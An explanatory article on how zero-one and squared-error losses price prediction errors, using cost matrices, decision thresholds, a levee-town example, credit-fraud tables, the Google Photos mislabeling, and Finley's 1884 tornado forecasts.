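# Zero-one loss and squared-difference loss: how they price prediction errors, and what they leave out

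## What a prediction error costs, and how a loss function records it

In statistics and machine learning, a loss function assigns a number, called the loss, to each pair of prediction and outcome. The prediction is what a person or program states in advance, such as "no rain tomorrow" or "half an inch of rain", and the outcome is what then happens. A loss of zero normally means the prediction was exactly right, and a larger loss means a worse error.

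Two loss functions are standard. Zero-one loss applies to labels, such as "flood" and "no flood". It is 0 for the right label and 1 for any wrong one, so its average over many predictions is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that rate. For a yes-or-no prediction, the loss is 1 for both a false alarm (predicting an event that does not happen) and a miss (failing to predict one that does). Squared-difference loss, also called squared error, applies to numbers and is the square of the difference between the predicted and actual values. If a forecaster predicts a river level of 40 feet and the river reaches 43, the loss is 9. If the river reaches 46 feet, the error is twice as large and the loss is 36.

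A forecaster does not know the outcome when predicting, but can calculate the expected loss, which is the average loss with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If the probability of rain is 0.3, the expected zero-one loss is 0.3 for predicting "dry" and 0.7 for predicting "rain".

The idea of assigning a loss to each error is about two centuries old. It seems to go back to Laplace and then Gauss, as Neyman (1956) pointed out in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*. Gauss compared taking a measurement to a game of chance in which the player can only lose, and calculated the game's risk by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. He conceded that it is not at all obvious what loss to attach to a given error, and that the choice is partly up to us. The statistician Jerzy Neyman brought up this passage in the 1950s during a dispute with Ronald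 Fisher, who thought that assigning losses to faulty judgments belonged in factory inspection and not in science.

A common starting point for a probability is the base rate, which is how often the event happens among all cases. If a river floods in 5 springs out of 100, the base rate is 5 percent. A forecaster who has looked at this winter's snow may give a higher or lower probability. Forecasts are calibrated when the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain. Calibration alone does not make forecasts informative, because someone who quotes the base rate every day of the year will be well calibrated without telling the public whether rain is more or less likely tomorrow than on any other day.

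Economists usually work with utility, a number for how good a result is. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so minimizing expected loss is the same as maximizing expected utility. Abraham Wald built statistical decision theory on this basis. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he treated the loss from each decision in each possible state of the world as information the statistician needs before starting. He allowed a simplified version with only the values 0 and 1, partly for problems where people find it hard to put a number on the damage.

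Zero-one loss entered Wald's theory as a stand-in for the real consequences of errors. The economist Francis Edgeworth had already described what a full account would need, in an 1887 passage quoted in *Decision functions*, a textbook chapter on Wald's theory. Edgeworth wrote that the value to report is less the one most likely to be right than the most advantageous one, given "the frequency and the seriousness of the error". An error rate measures only the frequency. Squared-difference loss also accounts for seriousness, which it measures by distance from the truth, but that distance can be very different from the harm done.

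### Training, grading and stating the cost

People use loss functions to train a model, to grade it, and to state how much harm its errors do in the world. They often use the same formula for all three.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to lower its average loss on past examples. This works best when the loss responds smoothly to small changes. But under zero-one loss, a model that raises its probability of rain from 0.60 to 0.61 still predicts "rain" and has the same loss, so the training program can't use the loss to determine which way to adjust the numbers. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that, for this kind of reason, practitioners rarely optimize accuracy directly. Practitioners instead train on squared error or log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave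 to what actually happened), which they choose largely for mathematical convenience.

Grading comes after training, when someone wants to know which of several finished models is best. Accuracy is widely used for this. Flores and colleagues had a language model go through 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and at two of the three it found accuracy in more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers. The Brier score, which is squared-difference loss applied to a stated probability and an outcome coded 0 or 1, appeared in fewer than 15 percent. They stress that grading a finished model with squared error is different from training one with it, even though the formula is the same.

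The cost of a prediction error depends on what a false alarm or a miss does to the people affected, and on how bad we judge those effects to be. People usually record these costs in a cost matrix, a table giving the cost of each prediction under each outcome. Data on past predictions can't fill in that table. Someone has to find out what treatment costs, or decide how bad it is to jail an innocent person compared with releasing a guilty one.

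The medical-imaging paper *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) separates the training loss, the grades used for evaluation, and the harm from errors. It compares networks trained with different loss functions, including a new one for ordered classes, and reports accuracy along with several other grades. Its main criterion is the average cost of errors, which represents harm and is calculated from a cost matrix fixed beforehand. On one network, the new loss reached an accuracy of 0.784 and an average cost of 1.081, against 0.782 and 1.095 for the closest rival. The rival was slightly ahead on a measure of agreement between predicted and true classes. The margins are so small that the choice of grade hardly matters, and the cost matrix was symmetric, so the comparison was not a demanding test.

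A formula can mislead when someone picks it because it trains well, or because everyone else grades with it, and then reads its value as a measure of how much harm errors do. Anyone who reads a sentencing tool's accuracy this way treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad, which few people would accept if asked. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns against basing deployment decisions on criteria that are "mathematically valid but practically misleading".

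*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) defines a grade as decision-aligned if it ranks models in the same order as their average usefulness across a family of later decisions, for some fixed weighting of those decisions. For yes-or-no decisions, accuracy meets this definition only if all the weight is on the case where a false alarm and a miss are equally harmful. Two widely used measures of calibration error do not meet it under any weighting.

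It can be reasonable to train a model on one formula and care about another. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) compares different versions of the error for training assessors, which are models that predict how large another system's errors will be. A logistic version did best in every situation tested, which the paper lists among its surprising results. Which formula works best for training is an empirical question, and a good training result doesn't show that the formula measures how much harm errors do.

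*Some Thoughts About the Design of Loss Functions* (Hennig and Kutlukaya, 2007) describes a restaurant chain that wanted to predict the turnover of new branches from data on 154 existing ones. The paper compares five ways of fitting a prediction formula, grading each on branches left out of the fitting. One of them, least squares, makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible on the branches used for fitting. On the left-out branches, it came only second even by squared-difference loss, and fourth by the plain size of the error. The client was confidential, so the restaurant story is made up, but the rankings are real.

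Neither grade suited the company's needs. Once a forecast is wrong enough to be useless, the size of the error hardly matters, because the managers will notice within months and can change the staffing or close the branch. So Hennig and Kutlukaya designed a loss that stops growing at that point, and asked the company to choose the point. The company first chose an error of 10 percent of true turnover, then moved to 20 percent after learning that no method came within 10 percent for even a third of the branches. With the 20 percent limit, least squares ranked last of the five methods. The gap between best and worst was only about 5 percent, so the wrong choice would not have ruined the company, but the order of the methods had changed each time the loss did.

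Hennig and Kutlukaya conclude that choosing a loss function means translating an informal aim into mathematics, and that the choice cannot itself be made mathematically, because judging one loss function better than another would require a further loss function. Someone has to say what matters, which in the restaurant case took two conversations with the client.

### A town behind a 50-foot levee

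Floods clearly show how an error's grade can differ from its cost, because where there is a levee, a small difference in water level can make an enormous difference in damage. In spring 1997 the Red River of the North set records along most of its course in the northern United States. The National Weather Service judged the overall quality of its forecasts and outlooks for the river excellent, with difficulties at three places. One was East Grand Forks, Minnesota, across the river from Grand Forks, North Dakota. According to the National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, the crest there was 54.35 feet, 5.35 feet above the outlook, while the crests at all other points were within one or two feet of theirs. The levees at Grand Forks could hold back 52 feet, by the figures in FEMA's *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022). The National Weather Service attributed $3.6 billion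 of the roughly $4 billion in damage along the American part of the river to the area in and around those two towns.

The agency's survey attributes the error to an unprecedented combination of river conditions, which a different scoring formula would not have changed. Still, the season's forecasts had a good average score despite the disaster. Squared-difference loss would have ranked the East Grand Forks error as the worst, but only because of its size in feet. With a 60-foot levee, the same 5.35-foot error would have had the same loss, but nobody would have been flooded. The survey recommended finding better ways to estimate and convey uncertainty. MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reported that ten years later the agency's forecasters were stressing uncertainty in stronger terms.

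An invented town with rounder numbers makes the arithmetic easier. It has a 50-foot levee. This spring the river will crest at 40 feet with probability 0.95 or at 54 feet with probability 0.05. Sandbags cost 1 million dollars and protect the town fully. Without them, a crest above the levee costs the town 50 million dollars. The town has to decide whether to buy sandbags before it knows which crest is coming.

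| Decision | Cost if the river crests at 40 feet | Cost if the river crests at 54 feet | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy sandbags | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Do nothing | 0 | 50 million | 2.5 million |

The last column multiplies each cost by its probability. Doing nothing costs 0.05 times 50 million, or 2.5 million, on average, which is two and a half times the cost of the sandbags. The sandbags are worth buying at any flood probability above 2 percent.

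Now suppose the town council asks its forecaster whether there will be a flood and grades the answer as right or wrong, which is zero-one loss. "No flood" has a 5 percent chance of being wrong and "flood" a 95 percent chance, so the forecaster answers "no flood". If the council instead asks for a height in feet and grades it by squared difference, the best forecast is 40.7 feet, the probability-weighted mean of 40 and 54. This number has the smallest expected squared difference from the actual crest, even though the river will not crest at 40.7 feet in either case. The forecast is more than nine feet below the top of the levee.

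Either way the council hears that the town is safe, and buys no sandbags.

The forecaster has the probabilities exactly right and has given the best answer to each question. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) argues that anyone who wants a single-valued forecast should tell the forecaster in advance how they will score it, or which feature of the range of possibilities to report. The council did so, but it made no difference because the scoring included neither the 1 million nor the 50 million. If the flood damage were 5 billion, the best answers would still be "no flood" and 40.7 feet.

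The council may take a long time to learn from experience that it is making a mistake. If it faced the same odds every year and never bought sandbags, it would have about a 60 percent chance of going ten springs without a flood. It would then have saved 10 million, and its forecaster would have been right every time.

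## Zero-one loss and the cost matrix behind it

The town's forecaster can be right ten springs in a row because "no flood" is the more probable answer every spring. Under zero-one loss, the most probable answer is always the best one. Suppose a forecaster gives labels A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Predicting A is wrong if the outcome is B or C, so its expected loss is 0.5. The expected loss is 0.7 for predicting B and 0.8 for C. In general, predicting a label with probability p has an expected loss of 1 − p, which is smallest for the label with the largest p.

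With two labels, the more probable one has a probability above one half. Under zero-one loss, a doctor should therefore answer "no tumor" whether the estimated chance of a tumor is 49 percent or 1 percent.

Zero-one loss is appealing partly because anyone can calculate it by counting. If 940 predictions out of 1,000 were right, the accuracy is 94 percent, and nobody had to state a probability or decide how bad an error is. Cost figures are much harder to get. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* describes the difficulty for card payments. A missed fraud costs the amount of the purchase, but the thief may go on using the card, and the company's reputation may suffer. Blocking an honest purchase annoys the customer, leads to a pointless investigation, and can also hurt the company's reputation.

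Accuracy is also easy to interpret because it always lies between 0 and 1, whereas an average cost in dollars means little by itself. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) suggests dividing the average cost by that of the best fixed decision, which is the best decision that ignores the individual case. In the levee town, the best fixed decision is to buy sandbags every spring, at 1 million dollars. Never buying them costs 2.5 million on average, so it scores 2.5. If the town's forecaster scores above 1, the town would save money by ignoring the forecasts and buying sandbags every spring.

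Ferrer notes that expected cost appears in every textbook on statistical learning but rarely in machine learning papers. The main exception is speech processing, where researchers use it to grade programs that verify a speaker's identity or recognize the language being spoken. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also uses it in its regular evaluations of such programs. Someone must assign a cost to each type of error before these evaluations can start, which is evidently manageable when a field agrees to do it.

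### How often researchers grade with accuracy

The survey by Flores and colleagues covered three conferences: ICML, a large general conference on machine learning; FAccT, on fairness and accountability; and CHIL, on health. The researchers downloaded the papers, converted them to plain text and ran each one through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic. They prompted the model to identify whether the paper involved a classifier (a program that assigns labels), whether it reported experiments, and which performance measures it gave, with quotations as evidence. They then used a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to review the papers in which Haiku had found a yes-or-no classifier, and checked a handful themselves.

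Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8 percent at ICML and 61.3 percent at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 33.6 percent reported accuracy and 78.8 percent reported the area under the ROC curve. That area is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the event than to one without it. It depends only on how the model ranks the cases, which makes it useful for a hospital allocating a limited number of intensive-care beds. Like accuracy, it is calculated without cost figures. Flores and colleagues, following the statistician David Hand, object that when people use it for separate yes-or-no decisions, the model's own scores determine how much a missed cancer counts.

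The survey's figure of under 15 percent for the Brier score and log loss combined is less reliable than its figure for accuracy. Haiku had to choose from twelve permitted names for measures. The list included "mean squared error", which is the same formula as the Brier score, but not "Brier score" itself. The human check found that the models reported accuracy and the area under the ROC curve well. Only a very large undercount would change the overall picture.

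### From a cost matrix to a threshold

Suppose a false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and correct predictions cost nothing. The event has probability p. Someone who acts as if the event will happen pays F if it does not, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F. Someone who does not act pays M if the event happens, so the expected cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to:

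p > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If F and M are equal, the threshold is one half, as it is under zero-one loss, whether each error costs a dollar or a billion dollars. Anyone who picks labels by accuracy therefore makes the same decisions as someone whose cost matrix gives both errors the same cost, even if they never thought about costs. Ferrer notes that, for any number of labels, the error rate is the expected cost under a matrix with 0 for every right label and 1 for every wrong one.

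The threshold depends only on the ratio M/F. If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent.

In the levee town, a false alarm wastes 1 million dollars on sandbags. A miss costs 49 million rather than 50 million, because the town would have spent 1 million on sandbags even with a correct forecast. The threshold is 1/(1 + 49), the same 2 percent as before.

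Meteorologists get the same figure from the cost-loss model. A precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, and it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L, which for the town is 1 million divided by 50 million. If C is larger than L, the precaution is never worth taking, because it costs more than even a certain loss. Flores and colleagues credit the model to a 1922 paper on weather warnings by the Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström.

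The cost-loss model shows how strong the assumption of equal costs is. Accuracy would be the right measure for the levee town only if the sandbags cost 25 million, half as much as the flood. Flores and colleagues apply this reasoning to prostate cancer screening, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Grading a screening test by accuracy means treating erectile dysfunction as half as bad as death. Patients also disagree about how bad the side effects are, so no single ratio suits them all.

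The calculation can also be reversed to find the cost ratio implied by an existing threshold. Flores and colleagues report that doctors disagree about how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before they recommend tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent it. An older standard puts the threshold at 1.66 percent, and the US Preventive Services Task Force now recommends 3 percent. By the formula, the older threshold implies that a miss is about 59 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription, and the newer one implies that it is about 32 times as bad. Both ratios are far from 1, the ratio zero-one loss assumes.

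Other common grades imply cost ratios too. The balanced error rate is the average of the error rate when the event happened and the error rate when it did not. Researchers often use it when one label is much rarer than the other. Ferrer shows that it amounts to giving an error a higher cost the rarer the true label is. With a flood probability of 5 percent, dry springs are 19 times as common as floods, so a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. This is closer to the town's true ratio of 49, but only by luck, because the 19 depends on how often the river floods and not on what the levee protects.

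The threshold rule needs calibrated probabilities. If a forecaster says 1 percent when the true frequency is 4 percent, a town that follows the rule will fail to buy sandbags when it should. The rule also assumes that the decision can't wait. Suppose the chance of a flood is 5 percent, which is above the threshold, but the town could wait for a later forecast that settles whether it will flood. Sandbags would by then cost 3 million dollars because of overtime pay, so waiting would cost 0.05 times 3 million, or 150,000 dollars, on average. Buying now would cost 1 million, so the town should wait.

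### One baseline for every entry

The formula gives good decisions only if the numbers in the matrix are sound. Elkan's first requirement for a reasonable cost matrix, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is that the wrong label must cost more than the right one, whatever the outcome. If sandbags cost 60 million dollars, buying them would cost more than doing nothing even in a flood, so the town should never buy them. In general, people can drop any option that costs more than some other option under every outcome.

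Two changes to a cost matrix never affect the decision, because they leave the same option with the lower expected cost. The town can multiply every entry by the same positive number, for example to convert dollars into euros. It can also add the same amount to every entry, for example to include the salary of a flood officer it employs in any case.

The threshold depends only on the extra cost of acting if the event does not happen and the extra cost of not acting if it does. In the levee town, these are 1 million and 49 million. They serve as F and M even when correct predictions also have costs, such as the cost of buying sandbags before a flood.

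Elkan's other requirement is that all the entries use the same baseline. He found this mistake in the cost matrix published with the German credit data, a well-known set of records for testing programs that predict whether loan applicants will repay:

| Decision | Applicant would default | Applicant would repay |
|---|---|---|
| Deny the loan | 0 | 1 |
| Grant the loan | 5 | 0 |

The matrix assigns no cost to correct decisions, but it measures the two kinds of error from different baselines. The 5 units for a bad loan are the money the bank lent, a loss compared with its position before the decision. The 1 unit for turning away a good customer is the profit the bank would have made by lending. A bank that denies a loan has the same amount of money afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so Elkan argues that both entries in the top row must be equal.

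He demonstrates the problem with two groups of four applicants. The first group has one applicant for each cell of the table. The bank loses 5 units on the bad loan, earns 1 on the good loan and breaks even on the two applicants it denied, so it loses 4 units overall. In the second group, all four applicants get loans and repay them, so the bank gains 4 units. The true difference between the groups is 8 units, but under the published matrix their costs are 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

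A corrected matrix would have 0 for both entries in the top row, and 5 and −1 in the bottom row, where −1 is a profit of 1. It gives the two groups costs of 4 and −4, which differ by the right amount.

The mistake doesn't affect individual decisions, because both matrices lead the bank to deny a loan when the probability of default is above 1/6, or about 17 percent. The published matrix also gives the right ranking of two models tested on the same applicants. Compared with the corrected matrix, it adds 1 unit for every applicant who would repay, and the number of those applicants is the same for both models. It does give wrong answers when the bank compares different groups of applicants, such as those at two branches, or reads the total as money lost.

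The published German matrix is consistent if its entries are read as regrets, though they are wrong as cash flows. Regret is the extra cost of a decision compared with the best decision given the actual outcome. A bank with perfect foresight would have lent to the good customer and earned 1 unit, so denying that loan has a regret of 1. Flores and colleagues deliberately use a matrix of the same form, with zeros for correct decisions, and call its expected value regret. Elkan recommends avoiding the confusion by recording benefits instead of costs and measuring each one from the position just before the decision.

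### A different threshold for each purchase

So far, every false alarm has had the same cost, and so has every miss. In many real problems the costs vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card purchase of x dollars. This time the entries are benefits, so a minus sign means a loss:

| Decision | Purchase is fraudulent | Purchase is legitimate |
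|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $20 | −$20 |
| Approve | −x | 0.02x |

If the bank approves a fraudulent purchase, it loses the full amount, because it is liable. Approving a legitimate purchase earns it 2 percent of the amount. Refusing a legitimate purchase annoys the customer, which Elkan counts as a $20 loss. Refusing a fraudulent one counts as a $20 gain, since it may prevent further fraud and help the police catch the criminal.

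If p is the probability of fraud, refusing has an expected benefit of 20p − 20(1 − p), and approving has an expected benefit of 0.02x(1 − p) − xp. Refusing is better when:

p > (20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x)

The next table gives the threshold for purchases of three sizes. The last two columns show the bank's average result if each purchase has a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent.

| Purchase | Refuse if the probability of fraud is above | Average result of approving | Average result of refusing |
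|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40% | −$0.82 | −$16 |
| $100 | 15% | −$8.20 | −$16 |
| $1,000 | 4% | −$82 | −$16 |

All three purchases are 90 percent likely to be legitimate, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would approve them all. With Elkan's figures, it should approve the first two and refuse the third. For a cup of coffee, the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud is above about 46 percent, which is close to the 50 percent threshold that maximizes accuracy. For very large purchases the threshold falls to just under 2 percent, so no single threshold is right for both.

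The $20 cost of annoying a customer is a guess, but the decision is not very sensitive to it. For a $100 purchase, the threshold falls from 15 percent to 9 percent if the annoyance costs only $10, and rises to 26 percent if it costs $40. The bank's guess could be off by a factor of two in either direction and still give a threshold closer to the right one than the 50 percent that comes with accuracy. Zero-one loss also relies on a guess, that the two errors cost the same, and in this case that guess is worse.

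### Thousands of labels

With more than two labels, the method is still to multiply the cost of using each label under each outcome by the probability of that outcome, add up the results for each label, and choose the label with the lowest total. This is difficult with many labels because each kind of error could have its own cost, and a program with 1,000 labels can make 999,000 kinds of error.

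In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell discusses programs that label photographs. He sees no problem with a program that only passes on probabilities, such as 70 percent for a Norfolk terrier and 30 percent for a Norwich terrier, and wants those probabilities to be as accurate as possible. The problem arises when the program posts a label, because posting is an action with consequences. Under zero-one loss, confusing the two breeds of terrier counts as much as labeling a person as an animal.

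The next table shows how much this can matter for a single photograph. The last column uses an assumed loss of 1,000 for labeling a person as an animal and 1 for any other error.

| Label | Probability | Expected zero-one loss | Expected cost with unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk terrier | 0.60 | 0.40 | 20.38 |
| Norwich terrier | 0.38 | 0.62 | 20.60 |
| Person | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Under zero-one loss, the best label is "Norfolk terrier". With the unequal losses, a 2 percent chance that the photograph shows a person is enough to make "person" the label with the lowest expected loss of the three. That label is probably wrong, so it may be better to leave the photograph unlabeled, as Russell suggests for cases where the losses are very uncertain.

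In 2015, Google's new Photos app labeled pictures of Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in New York, and a Black friend as "gorillas". The BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder* reports that Google said it was "appalled", and that one of its executives called the error high on the list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen". It also reports that the app had been labeling dogs as horses a few weeks earlier. An error rate gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, because it counts each wrong label once.

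Russell thinks Google almost certainly designed the program to minimize a loss that penalizes every error equally, though he grants that nobody outside Google knows exactly how the mistake happened. His guess is plausible because log loss, the usual choice for training such programs, depends only on the probability given to the true label. If a program gives the correct label "person" a probability of 0.3, its log loss is the same whether the other 0.7 goes to "statue" or to "gorilla".

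Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology gave a different explanation in The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023). They said the company had trained the program on too few photographs of Black people and had not asked enough employees to test the app before its release. Both explanations may be right. Poor data can give a program the wrong probabilities, and equal costs mean that it does nothing extra to avoid the most hurtful errors.

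Better costs would not have fully solved the problem, because their effect depends on the program's probabilities. If labeling a person as an animal is assigned 1,000 times the cost of the opposite error, the program should use an animal label only when it gives that label a probability above 99.9 percent. But a program trained on too few Black faces might have given a wrong label a probability that high.

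Google's solution was to stop using the label. When The New York Times tested the app eight years later with 44 images, it found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, chimpanzees, baboons, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's app had the same gap. A Google spokesman said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google acted as if its cost matrix gave the error so large a penalty that no stated probability could justify the label. The number of people using the app helps explain this, because even a well-calibrated program that assigned each label a 99.9 percent probability would be wrong about 1,000 times in a million.

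Removing a label prevents only the errors that involve that label. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a photographer complained that Apple's app had confused their late grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana, with a dog. Blocking the names of apes could not have prevented this. A cost matrix could cover every such error without the designer having to set a separate cost for each of a million pairs of labels. If the designer sorts the labels into people, animals and objects, there are only six kinds of error between groups, and one high cost for labeling a person as an animal applies to dogs as well as gorillas.

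## Rare events: when never warning gets the best score

When an event is rare, a forecaster can ignore it completely and still have an excellent error rate. The classic case dates from 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells the story of the experiment and the argument it started. From March to May, Finley studied weather maps and stated whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States were favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes over a period of 8 or 16 hours. He then graded "favorable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavorable" as a forecast of none. These were the results:

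| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6 percent. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who answered "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2 percent of the time. An earlier letter to the journal *Science*, signed only "G", made the same objection. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, quotes its remark that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95 percent. Beh suspects that G was Gilbert, but has found no proof.

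Finley could even have raised his accuracy by flipping a coin. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, works out what would have happened if Finley had flipped a coin each time he was about to forecast a tornado and issued the forecast only on heads. He would have had about 14 hits, 37 false alarms and 37 misses. His accuracy would have risen to 97.4 percent, although he would have missed 14 more tornadoes.

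The reason is the base rate. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8 percent of the cases, so the error rate is a very uneven average:

error rate = 0.018 × (share of tornadoes missed) + 0.982 × (share of quiet periods with a false alarm)

Missing every tornado adds only 1.8 percentage points to the error rate. A forecaster who predicted all 51 tornadoes but gave a false alarm in 2 percent of the quiet periods would have made 55 errors, four more than one who never gave a warning.

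Under zero-one loss, a warning improves the score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, 72 were wrong, so replacing them all with "no tornado" removes 72 errors and adds 28. His 8-hour forecasts for May were an exception, because eight of the ten warnings came true. Those forecasts were 98.6 percent correct, compared with 97.5 percent for always forecasting "no tornado". But "favorable for tornadoes" need not mean that a tornado is more likely than not. The chance of a tornado after one of Finley's warnings was 28 percent, about 15 times the base rate.

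### What Finley's forecasts were worth

If each false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and each miss a penalty of r (the cost ratio), Finley's record has a total penalty of 72 + 23r. Never warning has a total of 51r, and always warning has a total of 2,752 whatever r is.

| Cost ratio r | Finley | Never warn | Always warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 51 | 2,752 |
| 10 | 302 | 510 | 2,752 |
| 49 | 1,199 | 2,499 | 2,752 |
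| 200 | 4,672 | 10,200 | 2,752 |

Finley's forecasts have a lower total loss than never warning if r is above 72/28, or about 2.6, and a lower total loss than always warning if r is below 2,680/23, or about 116.5. Between those limits, they have the lowest total loss of the three strategies. At the levee town's ratio of 49, their total loss is less than half that of never warning, which beat them on accuracy.

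The limits depend on how often a tornado followed each kind of forecast, which is how the climatologist Wladimir Köppen presented Finley's results in 1893. A tornado followed 28 percent of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.85 percent of the "no tornado" forecasts. By the threshold formula, a cost ratio of 2.6 means acting when the probability is above 28 percent, and a ratio of 116.5 means acting when it is above 0.85 percent. Anyone with a threshold between these figures should take precautions only when Finley warns of a tornado. If the threshold is higher, the risk is too low to justify precautions even after a warning, and if it is lower, the risk justifies them even after a "no tornado" forecast.

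Most people who need severe weather forecasts probably have thresholds in that range. *GenCast* (2023), which introduced an AI weather model, gives about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical ratios of the cost of a precaution to the loss it prevents. This ratio is the decision threshold in the cost-loss model, so these values correspond to cost ratios from 99 down to 4. Finley's forecasts beat both fixed strategies for all of these values.

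The calculation is generous to Finley in one respect, because it treats a whole district as one decision-maker. A tornado hits only a small part of a district, so the chance that it would hit any particular farm after a warning was far below 28 percent. Another critic noted in 1887 that a larger warning area would catch more tornadoes but might be less useful if it alarmed many people for each one it helped. The calculation also counts each error separately, but people who have heard many false alarms may stop listening. Stephenson compares this to the boy who cried wolf. On the other hand, Finley said that his tornado reports were incomplete, so some of the 72 false alarms may have been correct warnings of tornadoes that nobody reported.

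### Rarity is harmless when the costs are equal

Accuracy can be a good grade for predictions of rare events when both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a sorting office handles letters for a city and a village, and 2 percent of the letters are for the village. A letter sent to the wrong place needs one extra van trip, whether it went to the city or the village. If a smudged address has a 30 percent chance of being in the village, the office should send the letter to the city. If every address were unreadable, the office should send all the letters to the city. Its 98 percent accuracy would then be a fair grade, because only 2 percent of the letters would need an extra trip.

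Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, make the same point with 100 cases, 20 of which have the event. One program never predicts the event, so it is right 80 percent of the time. Another finds 15 of the 20 events but gives 30 false alarms, so it is right 65 percent of the time. If a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss as 9, the first program's errors total 180 and the second's total 75. If both kinds of error count as 1, the totals are 20 and 35, and the program that never predicts the event is better.

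When one kind of error does more harm than the other, accuracy can mislead even if the event is common. If the levee town flooded in 40 springs out of 100, "no flood" would still be the more probable answer each spring, but never warning would be a terrible policy. The council would see, though, that its forecaster was wrong 40 percent of the time. If floods were rare, the same policy would get a score that looks excellent.

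A popular remedy is to rebalance the data, by training or grading a program on a set where both labels are equally common. Lombardo and colleagues warn that this can raise the total loss if missing the rare label is no worse than the opposite error. In the sorting office, a program trained this way would send a letter to the village whenever the chance that it belonged there was above 2 percent, and the vans would have to bring most of the doubtful letters back.

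### Gilbert's and Peirce's replacement scores

In 1884, Gilbert thought Finley had committed a "serious fallacy" by counting forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally hard. His first replacement score ignored the correct "no tornado" forecasts. It divided the 28 correct tornado forecasts by the 123 cases in which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 0.228.

Gilbert then allowed for luck. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over the 2,803 cases would expect 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, hits. He subtracted this number from both parts of the fraction:

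(28 − 1.8) / (123 − 1.8) = 0.216

Never warning scores zero because it produces no hits, and always warning also scores zero because chance would have produced all of its hits.

The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed another score in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, a short note published in *Science* later that year. He imagined that an infallible witness answers some of the questions and a completely ignorant one guesses the rest. The score is the share of questions that the infallible witness would have to answer to produce the observed table. This works out as the hit rate (the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast) minus the false alarm rate (the share of quiet periods in which he forecast one):

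28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523

Finley's record is therefore what we would expect if the infallible witness answered 52.3 percent of the questions and the ignorant one answered the rest, saying "tornado" to about 5.5 percent of them. A forecaster who never warns, or who always warns, again scores zero.

Both scores have a built-in ratio for how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, though neither requires the user to supply one. Under Peirce's score, each extra hit adds 1/51 and each extra false alarm subtracts 1/2,752, so one hit makes up for 2,752/51, or about 54, false alarms. This treats a miss as about 54 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm counts as one unit of loss, never warning and always warning both lose 2,752 units, while Finley's forecasts lose about 1,313. That is 52.3 percent less, which equals Peirce's score for his forecasts.

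Finley's balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error rate, is 0.761. Balanced accuracy equals (1 + Peirce's score) / 2, so it gives a miss the same weight relative to a false alarm as Peirce's score does, and both rank forecasters of the same cases in the same order.

*Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) discusses choosing a threshold to maximize Peirce's score, which medical researchers call the Youden index. For calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is the base rate. For Finley's data, this means warning whenever the chance of a tornado is above 1.8 percent. The threshold would be the same for an equally rare light shower.

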